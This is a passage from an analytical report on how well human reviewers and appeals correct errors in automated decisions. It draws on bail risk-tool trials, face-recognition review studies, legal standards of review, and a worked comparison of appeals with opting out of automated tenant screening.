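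In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor tool described earlier, only in randomly chosen cases. In every case, the judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which means release on a promise to return. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025).

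The study counted two kinds of wrong decision: setting cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who was then rearrested. The first kind is hard to count because no one can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, which is known as the selective labels problem.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Because cases were assigned at random, the two groups should contain the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose it is 75 in every hundred. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of those 75 without the tool and to 62 with it, the number of unnecessary cash bail decisions must have fallen from 15 to 13. We can tell that the tool prevented two of these mistakes without knowing the figure of 75. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted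 Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, relied on stronger assumptions because it tried to separate people who would offend only if released from those who would offend whatever the judge did.

Showing the judge the tool's recommendation made no detectable difference to the error rate, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants. It did move the judge's decisions toward the tool. According to the figures in the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and in 24.5% when it was visible. The override rate in the trial was therefore about a quarter, a little below the 30% that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report.

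Evidence from other places is mixed. In their *Supporting Information*, Ben-Michael and colleagues describe four before-and-after studies of reforms that included the Public Safety Assessment. Two found more releases with no change in missed court dates or new crime, one found less misconduct, and one found a lasting rise in missed court dates. They also describe an older trial in which a simple risk tool, combined with phone reminders, raised the share of defendants released on recognizance from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates. Courts had apparently been holding many people unnecessarily, and judges in that trial accepted recommendations to release them.

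### Was the Wisconsin judge better than the tool?

The tool never decided a case by itself in Dane County, but the researchers used its recorded recommendations to estimate a range for how well it would have done. In 357 cases the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, and the outcomes of those cases are known. In another 159 the judge imposed cash bail against the tool's recommendation, so the researchers had to consider the best and worst possible outcomes.

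Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool would clearly have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They found no significant difference between the two in the number of releases that ended in a new arrest. When they combined the two kinds of error, the tool did significantly worse than the judge for non-white defendants, but the result for all defendants was unclear. They also report in their 2024 preprint that the tool made significantly more errors than the judge when the outcome was a missed court date or a new violent arrest.

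The verdict therefore depends on how one weighs the errors. If an unnecessary cash bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest, the judge is the better choice. At lower weights, the data don't show which is better. The researchers tried weights from one-hundredth to a hundred and found none at which the data showed the tool to be the better choice.

The analysis used interim data from about 40% of the trial's enrolled cases, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method rather than as final findings. They also asked Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, to decide from the same facts. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's too, but this is weak evidence about current models.

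### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Judges in the two places rejected recommendations at similar rates, yet their overrides appear to have helped in one place and hurt in the other. The Wisconsin judge, when shown the tool's advice, rejected 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of recommendations for a signature bond. The mid-Atlantic judges rejected 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

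Much of the difference probably comes from the cut-off. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. A tool that recommends cash bail for more people will usually recommend it unnecessarily for more people, even if it ranks them by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judge and tool at the same release rate, but the Wisconsin comparison uses the tool's own cut-off.

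The two studies therefore answer different questions, and both could be right about the same court. The mid-Atlantic study compares how well people and the tool distinguish risky defendants from safe ones, and the tool usually does better. The Wisconsin trial estimates what would happen if the court always followed the tool, and finds that it would impose more unnecessary cash bail. If a tool is set too harshly, a human reviewer could improve its results just by being more lenient in every case, without being able to spot which people the tool had misjudged. But a lower cut-off would achieve the same improvement with less work, and would also help people who never appeal.

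The tools and the judges also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local data, while Dane County used one designed for courts across the country. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their trial as comparing the same judge with and without the tool. When one judge in ten outperforms a tool, the result could easily depend on which judge is studied.

### Where people do catch errors

Reviewers do better when the system makes a mistake they can see. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child maltreatment hotline workers who sometimes saw miscalculated risk scores. The workers were more likely to override the incorrect scores than the correct ones, according to the summary in a 2022 draft by Angelova and colleagues.

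The workers could hardly have managed this by distrusting the tool in general, because they would then have overridden good and bad scores alike. They presumably noticed when a score didn't fit what they knew about the family. A badly miscalculated score can obviously conflict with that knowledge, but a score that is calculated correctly and still wrong about a particular family is much harder to notice.

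Face recognition allows a more precise test of this kind of review, because researchers know for certain whether two photographs show the same person. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 untrained volunteers to check pairs of faces. Most pairs were false matches, in which one of four commercial systems would have accepted two different people as the same person. The rest were true matches.

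A face recognition system gives each pair of faces a similarity score and declares a match above some cut-off. The researchers took false matches from three bands. The easiest would pass in a system that wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, and the hardest in one that wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the easiest band and 21% in the hardest. A stricter system makes fewer errors, but those that remain involve people who look alike, so they are also harder for a human to catch. The volunteers' error rates also varied almost twofold between systems of about equal accuracy. The researchers think some systems may rely on the same features as people do, in which case the reviewer would tend to be fooled by the same faces.

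Stricter settings are still safer overall. Suppose a system compares ten million pairs of different people. At a setting that produces one false match per thousand pairs, it makes 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5% of them let 850 through. At a setting that produces one per 100,000, it makes 100, and reviewers who miss 21% let 21 through. But people may trust those 21 more than they should, because both a strict system and a human approved them.

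The reviewers also failed to accept a third of the true matches. This would be a serious problem in practice, where most matches are correct. If a system declared 1,000 matches and 990 were right, reviewers with these error rates would catch about eight of the ten mistakes but reject some 330 correct matches. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer, since the experiment used difficult true matches, counted "not sure" as a rejection and showed each volunteer three false pairs for every true one. But when a system makes few errors, reviewers who overrule even a small share of its correct decisions can do more harm than good.

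Appeals avoid this problem only to the extent that the people who complain are the ones with good grounds. But the volunteers had an advantage over most reviewers because nobody told them what the system had decided. Edakoth and colleagues warn that reviewers who know the system's answer may catch fewer mistakes.

### What helps a reviewer get it right

To correct errors, reviewers seem to need information that the system doesn't have. The volunteers looked at the faces for themselves, and the better bail judges made good use of facts outside the tool's formula. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar 2023 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that an algorithm's predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the case.

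But extra information isn't enough, because the weaker judges had the same reports and made worse decisions with them. In hiring, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees, even though they could meet the candidates and the algorithm could not. A tenant's record of paying rent on time bears directly on whether she will pay in future, but a pleasant manner on the phone probably doesn't. A reviewer who weighs both equally could lose much of the benefit of knowing the payment record.

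Reviewers could more easily tell whether their overrides correct errors or add them if they learned how their decisions turned out. Angelova and colleagues propose that courts regularly tell judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. The idea is sensible, but they didn't test it, and on its own it could make judges harsher because they would hear only about the releases that went wrong. Judges would also need to hear about the defendants they released who committed no misconduct, though they can never get the same feedback about the people they detained.

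Public pressure is a poor substitute for this kind of feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three economists found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The pressure made the judges more cautious for a few weeks, after which they returned to their usual habits. It didn't make them better at telling who was dangerous, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

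## How do deference rules and habits limit what a reviewer catches?

A reviewer can suspect that a denial was wrong and still uphold it. How sure she must be before reversing it depends partly on deference rules, which are laws, policies or working norms that set how much weight she must give the first decision. It also depends on how much trouble a reversal would cause her at work.

### Four standards of review

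American courts have unusually explicit deference rules, which lawyers call standards of review. The least deferential is *de novo* review, in which the reviewer decides as if nobody had decided before. She misses only the errors she would make herself, for instance because she relies on the same misleading file the software used.

Appeals courts review a trial judge's findings of fact for clear error, which means they reverse only if they have what the Supreme Court calls a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. A reviewer who applied this standard to a rejected tenant's case would have to uphold the rejection even if she thought it slightly more likely than not that the tenant would have paid the rent.

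Under the substantial evidence standard, which applies to many findings of fact by government agencies, a reviewer must uphold a finding if a reasonable person could have reached it from the record. This applies even when the reviewer is convinced that the finding was wrong, so an old eviction might be enough to support a denial despite sixteen years of good references. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court treated this standard as slightly more deferential than clear error but said the difference hardly ever changes a result.

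Abuse of discretion is usually the most deferential of the four standards. It covers choices that the law leaves to the first decision-maker, such as the length of a sentence. The reviewer reverses if the decision-maker applied the wrong legal rule, ignored something important or reached a result outside the reasonable range. The reviewer therefore upholds a harsh decision that falls within that range, even if a lenient one would also have been reasonable.

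Most companies that hear appeals about automated decisions can choose how much their reviewers defer to the original decision, because laws such as California's don't set a standard. American employer health plans are an exception. Department of Labor rules require a plan's internal appeal to give no deference to the first denial, and to be decided by someone who neither made that denial nor works under the person who did. A patient who loses the appeal can sue, but the court will usually defer to the plan's decision if the plan documents give the administrator discretion to interpret them. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), and many employers have since written such a clause into their plans.

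### What the reviewer may question

Even a fresh decision corrects little if the reviewer may ask only whether the organisation applied its system properly. Suppose a tenant score deducts 100 points for every eviction case on record, including cases the tenant won. A rejected applicant who won her case appeals. The reviewer confirms that the case is hers, recalculates the score and gets the same number. The denial stands because the reviewer may not ask whether a case the tenant won should count against her. Review would leave the same deduction in place for every other tenant who won an eviction case.

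A reviewer who asks only whether the model was applied correctly can easily catch some mistakes, such as a record that belongs to somebody with the same name, but will miss errors in the model itself. In Robodebt, an official who repeated the averaging would have arrived at the same false debt. To catch such an error, the reviewer has to be free to ask whether this particular applicant would pay the rent, or whether a court case should count against a tenant who won it.

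### Deference as a cut-off

We can model deference as the amount of evidence a reviewer demands. In the earlier screening example, 80 wrongly rejected and 40 rightly rejected applicants appealed, and the reviewer reversed 56 of the wrong decisions and 4 of the right ones.

Suppose the reviewer sums up each appeal as one number, the strength of the evidence that the denial was wrong. The number is noisy, because some good tenants have thin files and some bad ones write persuasive letters. Among rightly rejected applicants it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among wrongly rejected applicants the curve has the same shape but a mean of 1.8. The reviewer reverses the denial if the number is above a cut-off *c*, so

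share of wrong denials reversed = 1 − Φ(*c* − 1.8)

share of right denials reversed = 1 − Φ(*c*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A cut-off of 1.28 reproduces the original example. The table adds a lower and a higher one.

| Cut-off | How sure the reviewer must be that the denial was wrong | Wrong denials reversed, out of 80 | Right denials reversed, out of 40 | Correction rate | Overturn rate |
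|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50% | 72 | 12 | 7.2% | 70% |
| 1.28 | 80% | 56 | 4 | 5.6% | 50% |
| 2.3 | 96% | 25 | Fewer than 1 | 2.5% | 21% |

(The second column assumes that the reviewer knows two in three appeals are well founded.)

In all three rows, the reviewer reads the same files and is equally good at telling a wrong denial from a right one, but the correction rate falls by more than half when the cut-off rises from 1.28 to 2.3.

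The stricter cut-off leaves 31 more wrong denials standing and prevents between three and four mistaken reversals, so it is better only if a mistaken reversal does about nine times as much harm as an uncorrected denial. That is hard to believe for apartment denials, but more plausible for a lorry driver who has lost his licence because of failing eyesight, since wrongly restoring it could get somebody killed.

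A strict cut-off also makes sense when most appeals are unfounded. If appealing became so easy that 4,000 rightly rejected applicants appealed alongside the 80 wrongly rejected ones, a reviewer using a cut-off of 1.28 would reverse about 400 correct decisions to fix 56 wrong ones. With a cut-off of 2.3, the reviewer would reverse only 43 correct decisions. The landlord should then prefer the stricter cut-off even if a mistaken reversal did only a tenth as much harm as an uncorrected denial.

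The overturn rate in the table falls from 50% to 21% although the screening system hasn't improved. An organisation that judges its first decisions by how rarely reviewers reverse them could mistake this fall for an improvement. *An inspection of administrative reviews*, a 2025 examination of the UK Home Office's reviews of its own immigration decisions, records that someone suggested judging decisions this way. The inspectors replied that the measure works only if the quality of the reviews is assured and dissatisfied applicants see them as an effective remedy.

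What a reviewer catches depends on her information as well as her cut-off. If she sees only the file that the software used, and wrongly rejected applicants' files look as bad as those of rightly rejected applicants, the mean for wrong denials drops from 1.8 to 0. At a cut-off of 1.28, she then reverses 8 of the 80 wrong denials and 4 of the 40 right ones. That is 10% of each group, no better than choosing at random. Better information can't fully make up for a strict cut-off. If new evidence raised the mean to 2.5 but she used a cut-off of 2.3, she would reverse 46 wrong denials, fewer than the 56 she reversed with a mean of 1.8 and a cut-off of 1.28.

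### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Organisations can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with a recommendation by making it more trouble than accepting it. This can have much the same effect as telling them to disagree only when they are 96% sure, an instruction few organisations give.

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Officials accept or reject each recommendation, so this is concurrent review, not an appeal. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The training materials mention deportations and bail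 conditions.

The Home Office, as quoted by the UK's information regulator, the ICO, says that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff have no targets for how many they accept or reject. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs". Both could be true, because a target for finished cases also limits how many rejections an official has time to write. Suppose she must finish 50 cases in 400 minutes, and each takes five minutes to read and another fifteen to explain if she rejects the recommendation. Reading takes 250 minutes, which leaves time for ten rejections. If fifteen recommendations are wrong, she has to work late, read faster or accept five of them.

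Neither account includes figures on how often officials reject a recommendation or how many they wrongly accept, so the documents show an incentive to agree but not how much it affects decisions. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists the tool among the systems the Home Office is trying out or using.

Requiring officials to give reasons only when they override a tool might discourage overrides based on a hunch. That would be useful, because most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study made decisions worse by overriding the tool. But the requirement also discourages good overrides, particularly when the grounds are hard to put into words or the official is tired.

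A supervisor's approval is a heavier requirement of the same kind, but it doesn't always stop people from overriding a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that child maltreatment hotline workers tended to reject miscalculated risk scores even though a supervisor had to approve the override. Workers would probably need more nerve to bring a supervisor a case that was merely doubtful.

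### Who takes the blame

Blame raises the cut-off in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a chance *q* that a denial was wrong. Let *H* be what she loses by upholding a wrong denial, *R* what she loses by reversing a right one, and *B* the extra blame for having overruled the system. She reverses if

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × (*R* + *B*)

When *H* and *R* are both 1, a reviewer whom nobody would blame reverses whenever *q* is above 50%. If *B* is 3, she reverses only when *q* is above 80%, and if *B* is 24, only when it is above 96%. These thresholds match the three rows of the table, so enough blame could move a reviewer from the most generous row to the strictest even if the written rules stayed the same.

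A recommendation can also shield whoever follows it from blame. Albright's study suggested that in Kentucky it shielded judges who released people. When someone appeals a denial, though, the system has recommended against them, so it shields a reviewer who upholds the denial.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a general model of how recommendations affect decisions. In the model, a recommendation gives the decision-maker information, but it also sets a default that she is reluctant to depart from, for example because a departure might trigger an audit or because people feel a loss more keenly when they went against advice. This reluctance makes her follow the recommendation more than its accuracy justifies. Making the algorithm more accurate doesn't remove the reluctance, so McLaughlin and Spiess consider algorithms that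 withhold some recommendations. They show that withholding can improve the final decisions even though the decision-maker has less information.

In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts suggest that many judges think about blame in this way. They feared headlines about somebody they had released, and judges in one county referred to this fear as a rule named after the local newspaper. The study found that judges run a political risk when they release people against a score, but none when they are harsher than it advises. One judge admitted to citing a low score to justify a release that a victim opposed, so a lenient score can also protect a lenient judge.

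According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Albright's data, judges departed from the recommended default toward harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Reviewers who are free to disagree may use that freedom more readily in some people's cases than in others.

### Saving overrides for later

Officials who can't override every recommendation they think is wrong have to choose which ones to fight. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model an official who has a fixed number of overrides to spend on a series of cases. In each case she sees how much good an override would do (the gain, Δ) and then either uses one or saves it. Her best policy is to override if

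Δ ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

where *τ* is the number of cases left, including this one, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the most good she can expect to do in the cases that follow. The right-hand side is what she would give up later by using an override now.

Suppose a reviewer has two appeals left and can reverse only one more denial. Half of all denials are right, and reversing a wrong one does 10 units of good on average, so saving the reversal for the last appeal does 5 units of good on average. If reversing the first denial would do only 4, she should uphold it even though she knows it is wrong. Training her to read the system's output better would not help that applicant.

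Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often such an official overrides depends on how unequal the stakes are, not on their overall size. In a simulation with two cases and one override, the official used it on the first case about 32% of the time when gains were fairly similar. When a few gains were very large, the figure fell to about 20%, because it was better to save the override for a possible disaster. People with ordinary grievances do worst when a reviewer is waiting for a much more serious case.

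The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no algorithm at the time, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 household characteristics to reproduce their usual choices, and counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

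Caseworkers' overrides varied with the supply of housing. After a week in which about four more households than usual (one standard deviation) left transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were 19% lower. The odds of the opposite override were 10% higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The odds of an override of either kind were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays.

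Pokharel and colleagues treat the Monday figure as only descriptive, since households that waited through the weekend may have been in worse shape. The housing result is stronger, but it doesn't prove that caseworkers were saving up overrides, because anyone would find it easier to offer a place when one is empty. It does suggest that two households with the same needs could get different answers depending on the week. A landlord's reviewer might likewise find an appeal more convincing when an apartment is vacant.

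Some officials do have an explicit limit on overrides. Virginia, for example, instructs pretrial officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations, so an officer with a run of badly scored defendants is in the same position as the imaginary reviewer.

### Seeing the first answer

Forensic science offers some of the best evidence on what happens when a second expert knows the first one's conclusion. In 2004, after the Madrid train bombings, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two colleagues who knew the examiner's conclusion confirmed the match, and a court-appointed expert later agreed. The match was wrong, and the FBI apologised after the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man.

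In a study published in 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a real case some years earlier. The experts didn't recognise the prints and were told that they were from the FBI's mistaken Mayfield match. Three now said that the prints did not match, a fourth said there was too little information to decide, and only one stood by the original answer. The sample was tiny and the hint was extremely strong, but most of these trained experts changed their judgement of the same marks.

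Second examiners do much better when they work blind. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 169 examiners compare prints whose true source the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of the pairs that came from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same person. Different examiners had judged the same pairs independently, and the researchers found that a blind second opinion would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed ones.

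In a 2020 field study of bullet and cartridge comparisons from real casework, Mattijssen and colleagues also found that reviewers disagreed with the first examiner much more often when they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. The study couldn't show whether these reviewers were more accurate, because nobody knew for certain which gun had fired the bullets. Either way, a second opinion adds little if it nearly always agrees with the first.

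Someone who appeals an automated decision rarely gets a reviewer who is blind to the system's output. California requires the reviewer to analyse that output. The reviewer could still form her own view first, a procedure forensic scientists call sequential unmasking. A leasing agent, for example, would read the application and references, write down a provisional answer, and only then open the score. This requires little beyond the time to read the file properly. She still wouldn't be fully blind, because she would know from the appeal that the original answer was no.

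Time pressure makes the order matter more. One judge in the interview study said the score was most useful when he hadn't prepared and had to open the file with the defendant already in front of him, because "I don't have time to go through all the file." He also said that a high score normally makes him look for the reason behind it. That is good reviewing, but he won't be able to do it if his organisation allows him only five minutes.

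### Do people trust the system too much?

Automation bias could affect even a reviewer who faces no blame, paperwork or strict standard. The evidence for it is strong in medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of automated advice and calculated that erroneous advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong automated suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%. Even the most experienced radiologists therefore followed wrong suggestions often enough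 to become much less accurate, although this was a laboratory task with no patient waiting.

People may also get worse at catching errors as they use a tool more. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, these users were worse at noticing even obvious errors. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), cited by Lee and colleagues, found that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations, where they could have helped most.

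For courts, by contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on risk tools. They point to high override rates and the null result of the Wisconsin trial. In Virginia, the tool's influence on sentences fell over time, whereas growing dependence would have increased it. The laboratory studies they review also found modest effects; in one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

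This is good evidence that judges don't obey risk tools, but weaker evidence that they review them well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say their literature review is not exhaustive, and nearly all of the research is American. They also report an older study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, so judges who ignore software may be deferring to someone else.

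People can defer to another person much as they defer to a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. So having a person instead of software make the first decision wouldn't necessarily make the reviewer on appeal more independent.

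### A field experiment in college admissions

Admissions officers at a selective American university are a useful test case because they are employees who read thousands of files under time pressure. Lee and colleagues studied 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle. They used the same method to build two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission and were about equally accurate. One was trained on a single earlier year of decisions and the other on two. For each application, the officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random.

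The models' scores differed for 73% of applicants, usually by one or two points. Among these 14,305 people, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was displayed and 4.0% of those whose lower score was displayed. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.42 percentage points, and the effect didn't grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

The result counts against the fear that officers mechanically turn scores into decisions. The data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point, but only 4% of applicants get in, so a one-point effect would still change an applicant's chances by a quarter. The study also can't distinguish officers who gave the score real weight but ignored small differences from officers who barely looked at it.

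The university had also removed most of the pressures that lead to deference. It presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and didn't use it to accept or reject anybody automatically. The score came with no recommended decision, so an officer who disagreed with it had nothing to override. By contrast, when an applicant appeals an automated rejection, the reviewer starts from a decision that has already been made.

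### Are company reviewers like judges?

Judges have advantages that a company's appeal staff usually lack. No manager rates them on how many cases they close or how rarely they disagree with the software. They can hear from a lawyer for each side, and the law makes the decision theirs. An employee who reverses a denial is telling her employer that a system it bought, and perhaps a colleague who relied on it, made a mistake. Her employer can blame her if the reversal is wrong, but if she wrongly upholds the denial, the applicant will probably give up.

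Status alone doesn't seem to explain who defers. Radiologists followed bad suggestions despite their high status, while admissions officers, who have less, weren't visibly swayed by their scores. How the job is set up seems to matter more. The admissions officers read whole applications, and their employer expected them to use their judgment. The radiologists had a single image with a suggested answer beside it. A bank could give its appeal staff conditions like those of the admissions officers, but that would cost more than having them confirm scores.

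The findings about judges are therefore a poor guide to appeals inside companies, and are probably too optimistic. No comparable field study seems to have tested staff who review their own employer's automated denials, so how much they defer is unknown.

According to *An inspection of administrative reviews*, the British government is considering replacing the right to appeal to the immigration tribunal, where judges sit, with an administrative alternative in certain asylum cases. The new reviewers would be independent of the Home Office, which removes one reason to defer to it. The government has yet to write the rules that will determine whether they also decide cases afresh, and with evidence beyond the Home Office's own file.

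## What does refusal protect that an appeal cannot, and at what cost?

Even a reviewer who decides afresh, on good evidence and with no reason to defer, starts work after the first decision has taken effect. By then, the apartment a rejected applicant wanted may have gone to somebody else. Refusal prevents that harm and saves the person from having to argue against an existing decision. But the human decision she gets instead may be slower or less accurate than the system's.

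### Harm before the reversal

A successful appeal can't undo every loss. A court that releases a wrongly detained defendant can't give back the days he spent in jail or the job he lost by missing work, and a patient may get sicker while an insurer reconsiders her treatment. Monica Douglas won in the end, but only after months in an apartment she wanted to leave. Other losses are easy to undo, as when a lender reverses a denial after a month and makes the loan.

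The best appeal design suspends the decision until the review ends. American welfare offices have had to do this since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a Supreme Court case that Bellovin discusses in *Contestability*. New York had been stopping payments first and offering a full hearing afterwards, then repaying the missed benefits to anyone who won. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, reasoning that someone with no other income has to spend her time finding food and rent, which makes it harder to fight the decision. Waiting for a review without payments therefore hurts the people who appeal, and probably also means that fewer people do.

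Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require the same for disability benefits, although claimants then waited more than a year for a final decision. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra procedure against the cost to the government. The two sides disagreed about how often the agency erred. The reversal rate was 58.6% counting only decisions that people had appealed after a first reconsideration, and 3.3% overall. The gap is similar to the one between an insurer's overturn rate on appealed denials and the share of all its denials that appeals change.

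Private companies can suspend decisions too. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a US law from 1974, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing doesn't have to pay it while the card issuer investigates. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) treats this law as one of four working models for challenging automated decisions. Under a similar Medicare rule, hospital patients who appeal a discharge in time can stay until an outside reviewer decides.

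Unlike these people, a new applicant has nothing yet to keep, so the landlord would have to hold an apartment for her. Suppose an empty apartment costs the landlord $50 a day and a review takes ten days. In the screening example, 120 people appeal, and 56 who were wrongly rejected win. Holding 120 apartments would cost $60,000, or about $1,070 per corrected error, which seems reasonable if the apartment is worth $2,400 to the applicant. If 4,000 rightly rejected people also appealed, each correction would cost over $36,000.

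Suspension also makes such appeals more likely, because people gain something even if they lose. Someone the welfare office has rightly cut off might get eight more weeks of payments just by appealing. The office can ask for the money back, but people on welfare rarely have it.

Suspension doesn't work for bail, because a court that suspended a detention order during the review would have to release the defendant, which is what the prosecutor opposes. The only ways to limit the harm are to review the order within hours or to have a judge make the decision in the first place.

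Refusal avoids these problems only if the human decides promptly. If a landlord fills apartments in the order that applicants pass, someone who opts out could lose the apartment while she waits for a person to review her file, because the software approves other applicants in seconds.

### A first decision instead of a second one

An applicant who opts out still has to show that she would be a good tenant, but not that a machine was wrong about her. Showing that can be very hard if she doesn't know how the machine reached its result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual technical explanations of a model's output aren't enough to show it was wrong. It would help her to have evidence that equally accurate models disagree about her case, which is called predictive multiplicity. The researchers also question whether a decision should be automated at all if the decision-maker can't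 give people enough support to contest it.

A well-designed appeal can remove most of this burden. It could require the organisation to justify the denial from scratch, and the reviewer could form a view before seeing the score, as some forensic examiners do. But the reviewer would still know that the first decision was a denial. Applicants who refuse automated screening have no earlier decision against them, though refusing may itself raise suspicion. If only two applicants in a hundred refuse, a leasing agent may wonder what they have to hide.

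Refusal can also limit what happens to a person's data. If the landlord never orders a score, nobody can store it or use it for something else. An appeal usually requires the applicant to disclose more, such as proof of identity, references and perhaps an account of an old eviction. Even the best appeal process could only delete the score after it had been used. But refusal has little advantage if the leasing agent reads the same credit report that the software would have used.

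### When many people leave

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation treats badly can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. An appeal is a form of voice, and an opt-out is a form of exit, though the person leaves only the automated system and still deals with the organisation.

An appeal gives the organisation more information than a refusal does. *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on government AI, points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover an error that affects many others. But this helps only if the organisation acts on what it learns, and in Robodebt the Australian government lost hundreds of appeals and kept the faulty method. Refusals cost the organisation money whether or not it accepts the criticism. If thousands of applicants opt out, a landlord has to pay people to read their files, and has a reason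 to find out why they distrust the software.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, accepts that such a right would create friction. Automation makes it cheaper for a government to use its powers, and requiring a human raises the cost again. Whether that is good depends on which power the government is using. Huq gives the example of armed drones, where friction might prevent a rapid increase in killing. In a benefits programme, the same friction might mean that fewer people receive benefits.

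He doubts, however, that scattered individuals will put much pressure on a powerful organisation. Experience with online privacy supports him. For years people have had rights to withhold their data, but many give it up for a small immediate reward. A tenant who needs a home by the first of the month is in an even weaker position. Hirschman also warned that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation no longer hears their complaints. If well-informed applicants opt out, the people left in the automated system may be the ones least able to challenge it.

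### How accurate does the human have to be?

Refusal reduces wrong rejections only if the humans make fewer of them than the system does. In the screening example, the system wrongly rejects 1,000 of 10,000 qualified applicants, and appeals correct 56 of those errors. Suppose the landlord offers an opt-out instead and 2,000 of the qualified applicants use it. The system would have wrongly rejected 200 of them. To prevent more errors than appeals correct, the humans must wrongly reject fewer than 144 of the 2,000, or 7.2%.

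In general, refusal prevents more wrong rejections than appeals correct if

*h* < *e* × (1 − *k*/*r*)

where *h* is the share of qualified applicants whom humans wrongly reject, *e* is the same share for the system, *k* is the correction rate and *r* is the share of qualified applicants who opt out. The table keeps the system's error rate at 10% and the correction rate at 5.6%.

| Qualified applicants who opt out | Wrong rejections the system would have made among them | Human error rate below which refusal does better |
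|---|---|---|
| 560 | 56 | None: even perfect humans would only tie |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.4% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 7.2% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 8.9% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.4% |

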